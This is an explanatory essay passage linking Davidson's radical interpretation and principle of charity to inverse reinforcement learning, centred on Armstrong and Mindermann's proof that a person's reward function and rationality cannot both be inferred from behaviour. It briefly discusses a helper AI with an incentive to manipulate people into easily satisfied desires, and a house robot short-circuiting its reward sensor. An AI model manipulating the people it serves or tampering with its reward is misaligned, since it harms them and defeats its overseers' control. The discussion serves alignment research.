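Ludwig thinks we can't infer from the nature of language that a radical interpreter can succeed, because a language can serve for communication if people with similar beliefs and powers of expression can understand one another, even if it isn't open to every possible interpreter in every possible situation. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, objects more broadly that Davidson draws conclusions about minds from what an interpreter would have to assume. This is legitimate only if minds are by nature open to interpretation, and Ellis finds little independent support for that in Davidson's work. Thagard and Nisbett cite Colin McGinn's objection that we can see which objects a person interacts with, so we can start to work out what her beliefs are about without assuming that most of them are true.

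These objections make correspondence much the weaker half of charity, but interpreters could manage without Davidson's defence of it. As Ludwig says, they usually know they are dealing with human beings with bodies and surroundings like their own, and can use this to guess what someone is likely to think. Grandy and Lewis based their revisions of charity on a similar idea.

Both halves of the principle of charity have counterparts in inverse reinforcement learning. Boltzmann rationality makes coherence precise, and the economists' rational expectations do the same for correspondence but demand far more than Davidson does. He requires only that Ruth be right about most ordinary things, such as whether it is raining on her now, so she could meet his requirement even if she misread every forecast for a year.

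In his later essays, Davidson also extended charity to values. He argued that people can disagree about what is worth wanting only if they share many other values, just as they can disagree about facts only if they agree about many others. In a passage Rabinowicz quotes, the interpreter ascribes to the other person needs and values that he shares, or imagines he would share if he had that person's history. So the neighbour should be slow to conclude that Ruth wants to get soaked for its own sake.

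This part of charity would help a machine most, because it counts against strange reward functions that fit the behaviour perfectly. It is also the part most likely to mislead, because an interpreter who uses it will tend to find his own values in other people. Davidson agreed that interpreters cannot help relying on their own values. He denied that this makes their conclusions subjective, arguing that we have no other conception of what someone's desires are "really" like. He even thought this reliance gave an objective basis for comparing different people's interests. His argument would not reassure a person with unusual values whose interpreter had explained those values away.

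### From preferred sentences to beliefs and desires

In his essays of the early 1970s, Davidson took as evidence the sentences that a speaker holds true. He later decided that this was not enough, because to interpret abstract or theoretical words, an interpreter has to know what the speaker counts as evidence for what. For instance, if one sentence means that there is a patter on the roof and another means that it is raining, accepting the first should make the speaker more confident of the second. The interpreter therefore needs to know the speaker's degrees of belief. Davidson now returned to decision theory, the subject of much of his early work according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*.

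Ramsey had shown how to calculate a person's degrees of belief and desire from their choices among gambles. In *Toward a formal representation of radical interpretation*, Flaten (2020) explains why Davidson could not use this method unchanged. An experimenter has to describe the gambles in words, and an interpreter who does not yet understand the speaker's language cannot do that. The description can also change the choice. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same options were described by the number of deaths, only 22 per cent did.

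The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had a decision theory without gambles. It starts from preferences between propositions, such as preferring that the day stay dry to that the bus be on time. Davidson replaced the propositions with sentences, since the neighbour might be able to tell that Ruth would rather have one sentence true than another without knowing what either of them means. The procedure then has four steps:

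1. Observe which sentences she prefers true.
2. Use the pattern of preferences to identify the connective in her language that means "not both".
3. Apply Jeffrey's theory to obtain her degree of belief in each sentence and how much she wants it to be true.
4. Assign meanings under which most of the sentences she holds true are true.

"Not both" is a useful starting point because every other truth-functional connective can be built from it. If *p* | *q* means "not both *p* and *q*", then *p* | *p* means "not *p*", and (*p* | *q*) | (*p* | *q*) means "*p* and *q*". The sentence *q* | (*q* | *q*) means "not both *q* and not *q*", which is true whatever *q* means. *T* stands for any sentence of this form.

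In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a sentence is the average value of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose that a dry day is worth 10 to Ruth and a wet one −5, and that she thinks a dry day 60 per cent likely. *T* is true either way, so its value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. The value of *T* can never lie above or below the values of both a sentence and its negation. The neighbour therefore looks for a connective that satisfies two conditions for all sentences *p* and *q*:

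- if Ruth prefers *p* to *q* | (*q* | *q*), she likes *q* | (*q* | *q*) at least as much as *p* | *p*;
- if she prefers *q* | (*q* | *q*) to *p*, she likes *p* | *p* at least as much as *q* | (*q* | *q*).

"If … then" also passes this test, because "if *p* then *p*" is always true. To exclude it, Davidson required that, for some *p* and *q*, Ruth not be indifferent between *p* | *p* and *q* | *q*. Rabinowicz shows that "neither … nor" still passes, since it turns *q* | (*q* | *q*) into a contradiction, and Jeffrey's ranking excludes contradictions. He therefore adds that Ruth must like some sentence at least as much as *q* | (*q* | *q*).

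This test was Davidson's third attempt. In 1978 he used "neither … nor" and the principle that anyone who prefers *p* to *q* also prefers not-*q* to not-*p*. That principle holds only when *p* and *q* are probabilistically independent. In 1979 he tried "one or the other but not both", assuming that its value always lies between the values of its two parts. The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger showed him that this is not always true. Suppose Ruth thinks rain, cloud and sun are equally likely and values them at 0, 2 and 3. "Rain or cloud" is then worth 1 to her, and "rain or sun" is worth 1.5. Exactly one of those sentences is true when the day is cloudy or sunny, so "one or the other but not both" is worth 2.5, more than either part.

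Even the final test admits some connectives that are not truth-functional, such as "it is improbable that both". Rabinowicz notes that the neighbour could rule these out by also using the sentences that Ruth holds true. More seriously, the test works only if her preferences obey Jeffrey's axioms, which the neighbour cannot check until he has found the connectives in which the axioms are written. Rabinowicz suggests that the neighbour treat his candidate for "not both" as a hypothesis and see whether the rest of her preferences fit. The neighbour therefore relies on coherence before he has interpreted any ordinary words.

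Once the connectives are identified, the averaging rule connects values to probabilities. If we shift Ruth's scale so that *T* is worth 0, a dry day is worth 6 and a wet day −9. The weighted average of the two must be 0, so her probability for a dry day times 6 must equal her probability for a wet day times 9. She must therefore think a dry day 60 per cent likely. Jeffrey's theory derives the values and probabilities together from a complete ranking, but does not fix them uniquely.

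Rabinowicz thinks the procedure fails here. The theorem behind Jeffrey's method requires that for every consistent sentence in the language there is a stronger consistent one, and that for every infinite set of sentences there is a single sentence exactly as strong as all of them together. No language can meet both requirements, because a language has too few sentences, even if it has infinitely many. The method might still work approximately for a rich enough language, but Rabinowicz notes that this would need a proof, and that Davidson never discussed the problem.

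If the approximation is good enough, the neighbour now knows how confident Ruth is of each sentence and how much she wants it to be true, but the only words he understands are the logical ones. So he looks for what in her surroundings makes her confidence in each sentence rise and fall. In an example of Davidson's that Flaten quotes, a speaker is regularly confident of "The coffee is ready" when the coffee is ready and not otherwise. The interpreter therefore tries out a theory on which the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. He can then interpret more abstract sentences through their evidential links with simple ones.

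Some sentences will not fit the neighbour's interpretation. Ruth may be confident of "Sapa" on a dry morning when someone's hose is spraying her window. The neighbour could decide that "Sapa" means "water is hitting the window", or keep "it is raining" and conclude that Ruth is mistaken. Ellis emphasises that, for Davidson, the purpose of the concept of belief is to account for such differences between what people hold true and what is true. Once the neighbour has settled the meanings, Ruth's preferences among sentences become preferences among states of the world, which value learning is meant to identify.

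Radical interpretation remains a thought experiment. Flaten found only two earlier formal models of it, and tried out new ones on an imaginary interpreter and speaker.

### Systematic error and fifteen principles of charity

Psychologists have found many ways in which people reason badly. In one experiment, people see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to turn over as few cards as possible to check that any card with a vowel has an odd number on the back. Many turn over E and 5. They should turn over E and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule and nothing behind the 5 could. In another experiment, people say that a hospital with 15 births a day is no more likely than one with 45 to have an unusual proportion of baby boys on a given day. But if boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 per cent of the babies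 will be boys on about 15 per cent of days in the smaller hospital and 7 per cent in the larger.

Thagard and Nisbett, a philosopher and a psychologist, argue from such findings that strong principles of charity get in the way of understanding people. They distinguish principles for translating what people say, for interpreting their inferences and for interpreting their choices. In each of these domains a principle can have five degrees of strictness, which makes fifteen principles altogether:

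1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give any special favour to the interpretation that they are irrational.
3. Do not judge them irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing instead.
4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never judge them irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett recommend asking for an account of what people are doing instead, and reject anything stricter. They argue that even in translation, the original sometimes does contain contradictions. For example, Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment, and he meant to challenge the law of contradiction, so a translator who removed the contradiction would misrepresent him.

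Thagard and Nisbett concede that charity is easiest to defend for choices, because so many beliefs and desires lie behind any action that some hidden one might always justify it. But they think this makes charity too easy. When people bet badly in experiments, defenders of their rationality reply that they are maximising amusement or self-esteem. That may be so, but Thagard and Nisbett want independent evidence for it. They add that if we can never find a choice irrational, we can never help anyone choose better.

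Their scale also fits the methods of the previous section. Ng and Russell's original assumption of optimal choice means never judging a choice irrational. Boltzmann rationality allows random slips but no systematic mistakes. A machine that never judged Ruth irrational would have to conclude that she does not mind the rain or does not expect it, whereas one that followed Thagard and Nisbett's own principle could conclude that she forgets her umbrella, if it had evidence of how she forgets things.

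Davidson's defenders reply that we can recognise an error only in someone we take to be mostly rational. Before a psychologist can say that a student was wrong to turn over the 5, she has to assume that the student understood the instructions, wanted to follow them, could read the cards and believed they had something on the back. Ludwig adds that some errors may be smaller than they look. If a card sharp says "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace", we take him to mean that all the aces have the mark. Students who read the rule about vowels in the same way have a reason to check the 5. They also tend to see their mistake about the 4 when someone explains it. Ludwig quotes Ernest Sosa's analogy that if human eyesight falls short of some superhuman standard, it does not follow that most of us cannot see.

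Thagard and Nisbett suggest that many people make statistical mistakes because they have never learned the rules. Students without statistical training differ widely in how well they reason about everyday statistical problems, and training improves their reasoning significantly. This counts against the view, held by some philosophers, that everyone has a basic competence in reasoning, as every speaker has in grammar, and that errors are lapses in performance.

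The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they mean different things by "rational". Thagard and Nisbett mean meeting the best available standards of inference, many of which are only a few centuries old. Davidson means making sense overall, which someone can do while getting the hospital question wrong every time. The argument about background establishes that no experiment could show people to be completely irrational, because if they were, its designers could not say what the participants believed or were trying to do. But the argument does not establish that people are rational in any particular domain, or how much error is too much.

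It also does not establish that the background has to be rational rather than familiar. In a passage that Thagard and Nisbett quote, Stich suggests that we can easily ascribe errors we can imagine making ourselves, and that interpretation fails only with errors we cannot imagine making. The hospital error breaks a rule of probability, but we can easily imagine making it.

Davidson claimed that people are in general right about the mental causes of their own emotions and actions, because interpreters have to interpret them as being right. The evidence directly conflicts with this claim. Psychologists have tested such beliefs by working out what influenced people and then asking them about it. People often named factors that had made no difference and denied the influence of factors that had. Asking Ruth why she left her umbrella at home is therefore a less reliable check on the neighbour's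 theory than Davidson's claim implies.

Davidson thought irrationality posed a special puzzle for a theory like his. A person may judge that one course is best, all things considered, and take another. Normally, the mental state that causes an action is also a reason for it. Davidson proposed that in such cases one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. He thought this was possible because the mind contains partly independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories, each coherent enough by itself. Thagard and Nisbett similarly suggest that people organise their beliefs into subsystems, so that a contradiction in one need not affect the others. If minds are divided like this, an interpreter can find a great deal of local irrationality without giving up the assumption of coherence.

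However, that makes charity less informative for the neighbour. Davidson's argument rules out interpretations on which Ruth is hopelessly confused, but it does not settle whether she is indifferent to rain or forgetful, because someone who forgets her umbrella every morning can be coherent in nearly everything else she does.

### How the two programmes compare

| Element | Davidson's radical interpretation | IRL and assistance games |
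|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Behaviour, including speech and preferences among sentences | The policy, or samples of it |
| What the person wants | Desires, as degrees of preference for the truth of sentences | The reward function |
| What the person expects | Degrees of belief, which the interpreter works out | A world model, usually the true transition probabilities |
| How she acts on both | Norms of rationality, by the interpreter's own lights | The planner, such as Boltzmann rationality |
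| Interaction | Conversation in surroundings that both can observe | The assistance game |

The match is weakest for language. Davidson's interpreter works out what Ruth means at the same time as what she believes and wants, whereas standard IRL does not model meanings. An assistance game lets the person send signals, as in the paperclip example, but the robot can interpret them only because both players already know the game and its possible rewards. Davidson thought that the meaning of words depends on what in a shared world prompts people to use them. He therefore rejected Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a computer thinks by questioning it and judging its answers, because the questioner cannot see which things in the world prompt those answers.

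Davidson also argued that only creatures with a language have beliefs and desires in the full sense. When a dog barks up an oak, we say it thinks the cat went up the tree. Ludwig asks what the dog could do to show that it was thinking of a cat, and not just of a furry animal with whiskers. Most philosophers resist Davidson's conclusion, and Davidson himself did not regard this argument as decisive. IRL methods have no such restriction and assign a reward function to a simulated four-legged ant as readily as to a person.

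A second difference is what counts as success. Engineers usually suppose that one reward function is the true one, and take any others that fit the data to mean that they need more data or better assumptions. Davidson expected several interpretations to fit equally well even with all the evidence available. According to Ellis, he held that each of them would capture everything there was to capture.

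Value learning and radical interpretation also treat the assumption of rationality differently. Engineers can replace a planner that predicts badly, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their near-optimal model of human builders. Davidson's interpreter responds to bad predictions by changing his account of what the person believes, wants or means, while still assuming that she is largely rational. As Ludwig observes, if rationality is essential to being an agent, the only empirical question left at this general level is whether something is an agent.

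With β at 0, the Boltzmann formula describes a person who has a definite reward function but acts completely at random. An engineer can make sense of her as someone whose desires never affect what she does, but for Davidson, nothing would make it true that she had those desires.

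## Why reward and rationality cannot both be read off behaviour

An observer who does not assume that a person chooses near-optimally has to infer the person's planner and reward function together. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such an observer cannot work out what the person wants from behaviour alone. They also argued that it does not help to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit the same data. The impossibility proof takes one line, but the argument about simplicity combines proofs with a conjecture and is more open to criticism.

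The observer already knows the person's whole policy, including how the person would answer questions and respond to offers of help. The problem is therefore worse than the ambiguities of scale and potential shaping. Watching a rational person in a second environment helps with those ambiguities, but someone who makes mistakes may make different ones in each environment.

Martin is a smoker who throws his cigarettes away every morning and tells his sister that he wants to quit. Every evening he craves a cigarette, buys another packet and smokes. To keep the mathematics simple, suppose there are only two states, morning and evening, and two actions, smoking and throwing the packet away. Martin's policy π is to throw the packet away in the morning and smoke in the evening.

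Most people would say that Martin wants to quit but cannot resist the craving. This explanation is a decomposition (*p̂*, *R̂*). The reward function *R̂* scores throwing the packet away at 1 and smoking at −1. The planner *p̂* takes the higher-scoring action in the morning but smokes in the evening regardless of the scores. A decomposition that agrees with ordinary human judgement is a *sensible pair*.

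### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π.
- For every planner *p* and every policy π that *p* can produce, there is a reward function *R* with *p*(*R*) = π.

To prove the first half, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so *p*(*R*) = π for the chosen *R*. The second half is true by definition. The claim that all Martin wants is to win an Olympic marathon fits his behaviour perfectly, provided that he would behave the same way whatever he wanted. Behaviour rules out some planners, such as one that throws cigarettes away in every state, but no reward functions.

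Assigning probabilities does not help the observer either. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. Two decompositions of the same policy make all of Martin's actions equally likely, so, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, their relative probability never changes. An observer who begins by thinking the sensible pair three times as likely as some rival will still think so after watching Martin for a lifetime. That preference comes entirely from the probabilities the observer gave to planners at the start. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

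They call the proof trivial. An observer could refuse to consider a planner that ignores its input, since it is not a serious theory of how anyone acts, but the grounds for refusing have to come from something other than behaviour. Some planners that do respond to rewards cause the same problem. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two examples. We might want a machine to infer that a man who drinks coffee every morning would rather not need it, and that drinking it is a kind of mistake. By similar reasoning, the machine could infer that people want heroin, since they would be happy on it and seek more, and that their mistake is never trying it.

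### Three degenerate pairs and a change of sign

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions that fit any policy whatever. They call these pairs *degenerate*.

- The *indifferent planner* *p*π returns π for every reward function. Pair it with a reward function that is zero everywhere.
- The *greedy planner* *p*ᵍ takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Pair it with *R*π, which gives 1 to the action that π takes in each state and 0 to every other action.
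- The *anti-greedy planner* −*p*ᵍ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Pair it with −*R*π.

They also show how to turn any decomposition into its opposite. For a planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that treats every reward function as if its sign were reversed, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Applying −*p* to −*R* reverses the sign twice, which gives

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

So if (*p*, *R*) fits the policy, (−*p*, −*R*) does too. In Martin's case, a machine that wanted to help would act very differently under each of these decompositions:

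| Pair | What Martin wants | How he acts on it | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: (*p̂*, *R̂*) | To quit | Well in the morning; in the evening he smokes regardless | Hide his cigarettes in the evening |
| Indifferent: (*p*π, 0) | Nothing | He would do the same whatever he wanted | Anything, since no outcome is better for him than another |
| Greedy: (*p*ᵍ, *R*π) | To do exactly what he does | Perfectly | Leave him alone |
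| Anti-greedy: (−*p*ᵍ, −*R*π) | To do anything else | He always picks the worst action | Stop whatever he is about to do, morning and evening |
| Flipped: (−*p̂*, −*R̂*) | To smoke | Badly in the morning; in the evening he smokes regardless | Stop him throwing his cigarettes away |

The greedy pair takes all of Martin's choices at face value. The flipped pair is more disturbing because, like the sensible pair, it describes a man with a definite aim who pursues it imperfectly. Under the sensible pair, Martin goes wrong in the evening, when he smokes, whereas under the flipped pair he goes wrong in the morning, when he throws away something he wants and tells his sister the opposite of the truth. We cannot use his words to decide between the two pairs, because speaking is also behaviour, and each planner accounts for it.

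The same notation covers manipulation. Suppose a helper showed Martin an advertisement so effective that he began to smoke in the morning too. He may be rational and now have a taste for morning cigarettes, or he may still want to quit but have had his planner overridden by the advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves that reward function badly. An observer therefore has to settle on a reward function before it can recognise manipulation. They add that a helper may have an incentive to manipulate. If it assigns a small probability to people really wanting whatever it makes them pursue, it may expect to do best by giving Martin desires that are very easy to satisfy.

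### How badly a helper could do

*Regret* measures the cost of acting on the wrong reward function. If a helper follows a policy σ and the person's true reward function is *R*, the regret is the best total reward that any policy could have earned minus the total that σ earns:

Reg(σ, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*σ(*R*).

Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. For rewards between −1 and 1, the proof goes like this:

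1. Choose the reward function *R* with the widest gap between the best and worst policies. Call the best total *M* and the worst *m*.
2. Let *v* be what the helper's policy earns under *R*. Reversing the sign of *R* reverses every total, so under −*R* the helper earns −*v*, and the best available total is −*m*.
3. The helper's regret is therefore *M* − *v* under *R*, and *v* − *m* under −*R*.
4. These add up to *M* − *m*, the greatest regret possible, so at least one of them is half of it or more.

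Suppose *M* is 10 and *m* is −10. A helper that does everything it can for *R* has no regret if *R* is right, but a regret of 20 if −*R* is right. A helper that hedges and earns 0 either way has a regret of 10 in both cases. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result for any sufficiently rich set of candidate reward functions. If one candidate rewards only being in the kitchen and another rewards only being in the garden, alternating is safest, and it loses half the attainable value under each.

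Everitt and colleagues studied machines whose reward signal might be faulty. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. It might decide that this reading is false and bake cakes instead. But if any reading could be faulty, the reward for cakes might be the false one and the reward for the shower genuine. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to people by treating the planner as the fault between what a person wants and what an observer sees.

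A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft thought this step added little and advised them to put more weight on simplicity. Everitt and colleagues thought their own result unsurprising, because if the signal can go wrong in any way, it has no connection with the truth. The bound also applies to the worst case among all possible reward functions, including many that no human has ever had. A helper that could exclude −*R̂* would face a much smaller risk. To get positive results, Everitt and colleagues assumed that the signal was reliable in certain safe states, such as when the robot was back in the laboratory. For Martin, the equivalent would be to assume that he acts on his real wishes in the morning, which the flipped pair contradicts.

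### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible pair

Scientists also face theories that no observation could separate. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle about, exactly as Einstein's equations predict. Physicists can reject the angels because they complicate the theory for no gain, but keeping them would make no practical difference, since both theories give the same predictions. The choice between two decompositions of Martin's policy does make a practical difference, because it determines whether a helper hides his cigarettes or protects them.

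To find out whether an observer could make that choice by preferring simpler hypotheses, Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out two standard facts about the measure. Changing the programming language alters every object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, and no algorithm can calculate the complexity of every object. An observer who prefers simplicity in this sense halves a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit in its shortest program.

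In outline, the argument that degenerate pairs are simple has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a decomposition (*p*, *R*) of π can obtain π by applying *p* to *R*, which takes very little extra code. So no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has π can write down each degenerate pair with very little extra code. To calculate *R*π, for instance, a program runs π, checks whether it chose the action in question, and returns 1 or 0.
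3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as the policy, and so about as simple as any decomposition can be.

The phrase "very little extra code" depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider four operations on decompositions: replacing a pair with each of the three degenerate pairs for the same policy, and reversing the signs of its planner and reward function. They call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these operations ever adds more than *c* bits to the complexity of a pair. Let *K* stand for complexity in such a language, and let (*p*, *R*) be the simplest decomposition of π. Then

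*K*(*p*π, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*,

and the same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. For any decomposition at all, the complexities of (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) differ by at most *c*, since reversing the signs a second time restores the original pair.

How small *c* must be is left to intuition. The reviewer who had doubts about the regret bound also objected that the draft put no upper limit on *c*. The number of pairs within *c* bits of the simplest can grow exponentially with *c*, so being "among the simplest" means little unless *c* is small. Even if *c* is only 10, an observer who halves the probability for each extra bit could still favour the sensible pair over the flipped one by 1,024 to 1.

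However, the same ten bits could just as well favour the flipped pair. Minimising penalties takes about as much code as maximising rewards. We can turn Martin's sensible pair into the flipped one by changing "better-scoring" to "worse-scoring" in the planner and swapping two numbers in the reward function. Any small difference in length depends on the programming language, and would be a poor reason for a helper to decide either way about Martin's cigarettes.

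### The conjecture that the sensible pair is complex

On the evidence so far, the sensible pair might still tie with the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann think it loses. Their Conjecture 9 is that, in a reasonable language, the complexity of a sensible decomposition of a human policy is not close to the minimum. Its status differs from that of the other results:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
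| Every reward function belongs to some decomposition of every policy | Proved |
| In the worst case, a helper's regret is at least half the maximum | Proved |
| In a *c*-reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are within *c* bits of the simplest | Proved |
| In a *c*-reasonable language, a pair and its flipped version are within *c* bits of each other | Proved |
| Ordinary programming languages are *c*-reasonable for a small *c* | Argued |
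| The sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjectured |

Armstrong and Mindermann say they cannot make the conjecture fully formal, because anyone who could define "sensible" precisely would probably have solved the problem already. They offer three arguments for the conjecture.

Human irrationality is very detailed. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible decomposition of a whole person has to specify the size of every such effect in every situation, because it implies how far each of the person's choices falls short of the best one. This shortfall is trivial to specify for the degenerate pairs, because it is always zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs and the same at every step for the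 anti-greedy pair.

Another argument is that people judge rationality differently. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's preferences violate the standard theory of rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition of Martin's policy into reward and rationality would therefore contain information about the culture and history of whoever produced it, as well as the information in the policy. Lastly, people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for deriving a sensible decomposition from behaviour.

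A critic can accept that the sensible pair is very complex and still reject the conjecture, because a human policy is very complex too. What matters is how much the pair adds. Up to a small error,

*K*(*p̂*, *R̂*) = *K*(π) + *K*(*p̂*, *R̂* | π),

where the last term is the length of the shortest program that produces the pair when given the policy. The conjecture requires this term to be large. But a policy already includes all the effects of anchoring, on chocolate and wine alike, and the shortest way to describe it might go through the person's real goals and biases. A billion digits of the square root of 2 look patternless, and a list of them does not mention square roots, yet a very short program for printing the list calculates one. If Martin's brain contains something like a wish to quit and a mechanism for craving, the shortest program for his behaviour may calculate both on its way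 to predicting what he does. It would then take few extra bits to pick them out.

The argument from detail doesn't answer this objection. The argument from varying judgements is stronger, because if one policy has several sensible decompositions, specifying one of them takes extra information. But choosing among a handful takes only a few bits, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not estimate how many there are. They call the failure of the long search indicative rather than a proof, and even that may be generous, because nobody involved had a complete human policy to work from. The doubtful reviewer at first called a formal version of the assumption strong and unjustified, then found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The conjecture is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

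Much of the result holds even if the conjecture is false. Simplicity would then no longer count against the sensible pair, but it still wouldn't reliably distinguish that pair from the flipped one.

### Choosing a different measure of simplicity

A critic could instead attack the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their theorem on simplicity is false in some languages. For example, Martin's sensible pair is by far the simplest in a language that represents it by the single character "0" and gives every other pair an extremely long description. The complexities of an object in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

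This reply helps the critic less than it seems to, because whoever designs a language with "0" for the sensible pair must already know which pair that is. A more natural proposal is to use a language with short words for human motives, such as "craving" and "regret". The sensible pair might well be simple in that language, but the language would also have a short word for "not" or "minus", so the flipped pair would be nearly as simple.

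Another objection is that the greedy pair wastes time, because its planner has to run the whole policy once for each available action to find the one with the highest reward under *R*π. A measure of complexity that counted running time as well as length might penalise this pair heavily. Armstrong and Mindermann reply in an appendix, with a sketch of a proof for two such measures. The indifferent pair avoids the penalty because its planner doesn't use the reward function and runs the policy only once. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also avoid it if the planner has access to the program that calculates the reward. That program is π with a little code around it, so the planner can extract π and run it once. The flipped pair needs no special treatment, since changing a sign takes almost no time.

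Others suggested limiting how the planner and reward function divide complexity between them. Limiting the complexity of only one fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring both to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann answer that hybrids are easy to build. We could say that in the morning Martin would act the same way whatever he wanted, and that in the evening he wants to do exactly what he does. By moving the boundary between the indifferent and greedy parts, we can divide the complexity in any proportion. The flipped pair also meets the requirement whenever the sensible pair does, because −*p̂* is about as complex as *p̂*, and −*R̂* about as complex as *R̂*.

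Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about people but reports no experiments with them, and that existing methods come with guarantees and perform well enough even though they do not recover the true reward. The theorems need no experiments because they hold for any policy, but Conjecture 9 is about human beings, and data could count for or against it. The success of existing methods is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, because those methods assume a planner.

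### Scoring a decomposition by how capable it makes the agent

Some alignment researchers reply that Armstrong and Mindermann measured the wrong thing. A good explanation of someone's behaviour in terms of goals should credit the person with an achievement: the goal should be simple to state, and doing as well at it as they do should be hard. We can turn this into a score for a reward function *R*:

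score = (complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well by *R*) − (complexity of *R* and of the beliefs that go with it).

Complexity here should include running time, because a very short program could in principle play perfect chess by trying every possible line of play. Suppose a grandmaster's beliefs and her wish to win take 5,000 bits to describe, and that the simplest practical program that plays as well as she does has a complexity of a million. These numbers are invented, but they show how the score treats each kind of explanation:

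| What the grandmaster wants | Simplest policy that does as well | Complexity of the goal and beliefs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | About 0 |
| Nothing | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | About 0 |
| To lose | A few hundred | 5,000 | Below 0 |

The last row matters most. A very short program that gives its queen away is much better at losing than a grandmaster is, so the score separates a reward function from its negative. Simplicity could not do this because it depends only on the length of each explanation, whereas the score also depends on how well the person achieves the goal that the explanation ascribes to her.

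It works less well for Martin. A tiny program that always throws the packet away is better at quitting than he is, so *R̂* scores nothing. With only two states and two actions, no other reward function scores much either. If we apply the score to his whole life, it may correctly identify many things he pursues with skill, such as keeping his job or bringing up his children. But it will tend to count the evening cigarette as another thing he wants, because adding that goal takes few bits and makes him look more successful, whereas a wish to quit makes him look like a failure every evening. As Armstrong and Mindermann say about economists' practice of inferring preferences from choices, someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

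It is also unclear how precisely the score determines a goal. Its supporters hoped to prove that all the high-scoring goals of a sufficiently capable agent lead to nearly the same behaviour. An early formal version of this conjecture appears to be false, and it is not known whether some other version is true. A proof would be most informative about agents that are close to perfect and so need the least help.

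*Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a system is to be an agent, described by the function it optimises, rather than a device, described directly by its responses to inputs. The indifferent pair in effect treats Martin as a device. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts a maximum-entropy method from IRL to measure how far behaviour is directed at a given utility function, or at any function in a given class. Somebody still has to choose the class, and a class that includes *R*π contains a perfect fit for any policy.

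*measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposes to measure capability before considering goals. On this measure, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to obtain things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as energy. An observer would then compare equally intelligent agents of the same design and ask how else they differ. But the essay acknowledges that goals affect this measure of intelligence. An agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would score badly however cleverly it pursued that goal, and so would a very impatient agent. This is a problem in Martin's case, because the observer needs to find out whether his evenings reveal an impatient preference or a failure of self-control.

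*The Algorithmic Regulator* derives a goal from complexity alone. If a device such as a thermostat makes the record of a room's temperature much simpler than it would be with the device switched off, the device behaves as if it were trying to simplify the record. The paper calls this a representation, not a claim that the device is solving such a problem. It would be equally cautious to treat a high score for Martin's goals as a convenient description of his behaviour until there was further reason to think he has them.

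### Capability as a principle of charity

A rule that selects the interpretation on which a person is most capable is a principle of charity. Like Davidson's, it favours desires that make sense of what the person does, and it gives poor results for anything that is not much of an agent, since no goal would give a rock a high score. But Davidson asks only that a person be largely rational, so an interpreter with good reason can still find a particular choice irrational. This rule always scores an interpretation higher the more successful it makes the person, so it leans towards the sort of charity that Thagard and Nisbett thought would prevent us from ever helping anyone to choose better.

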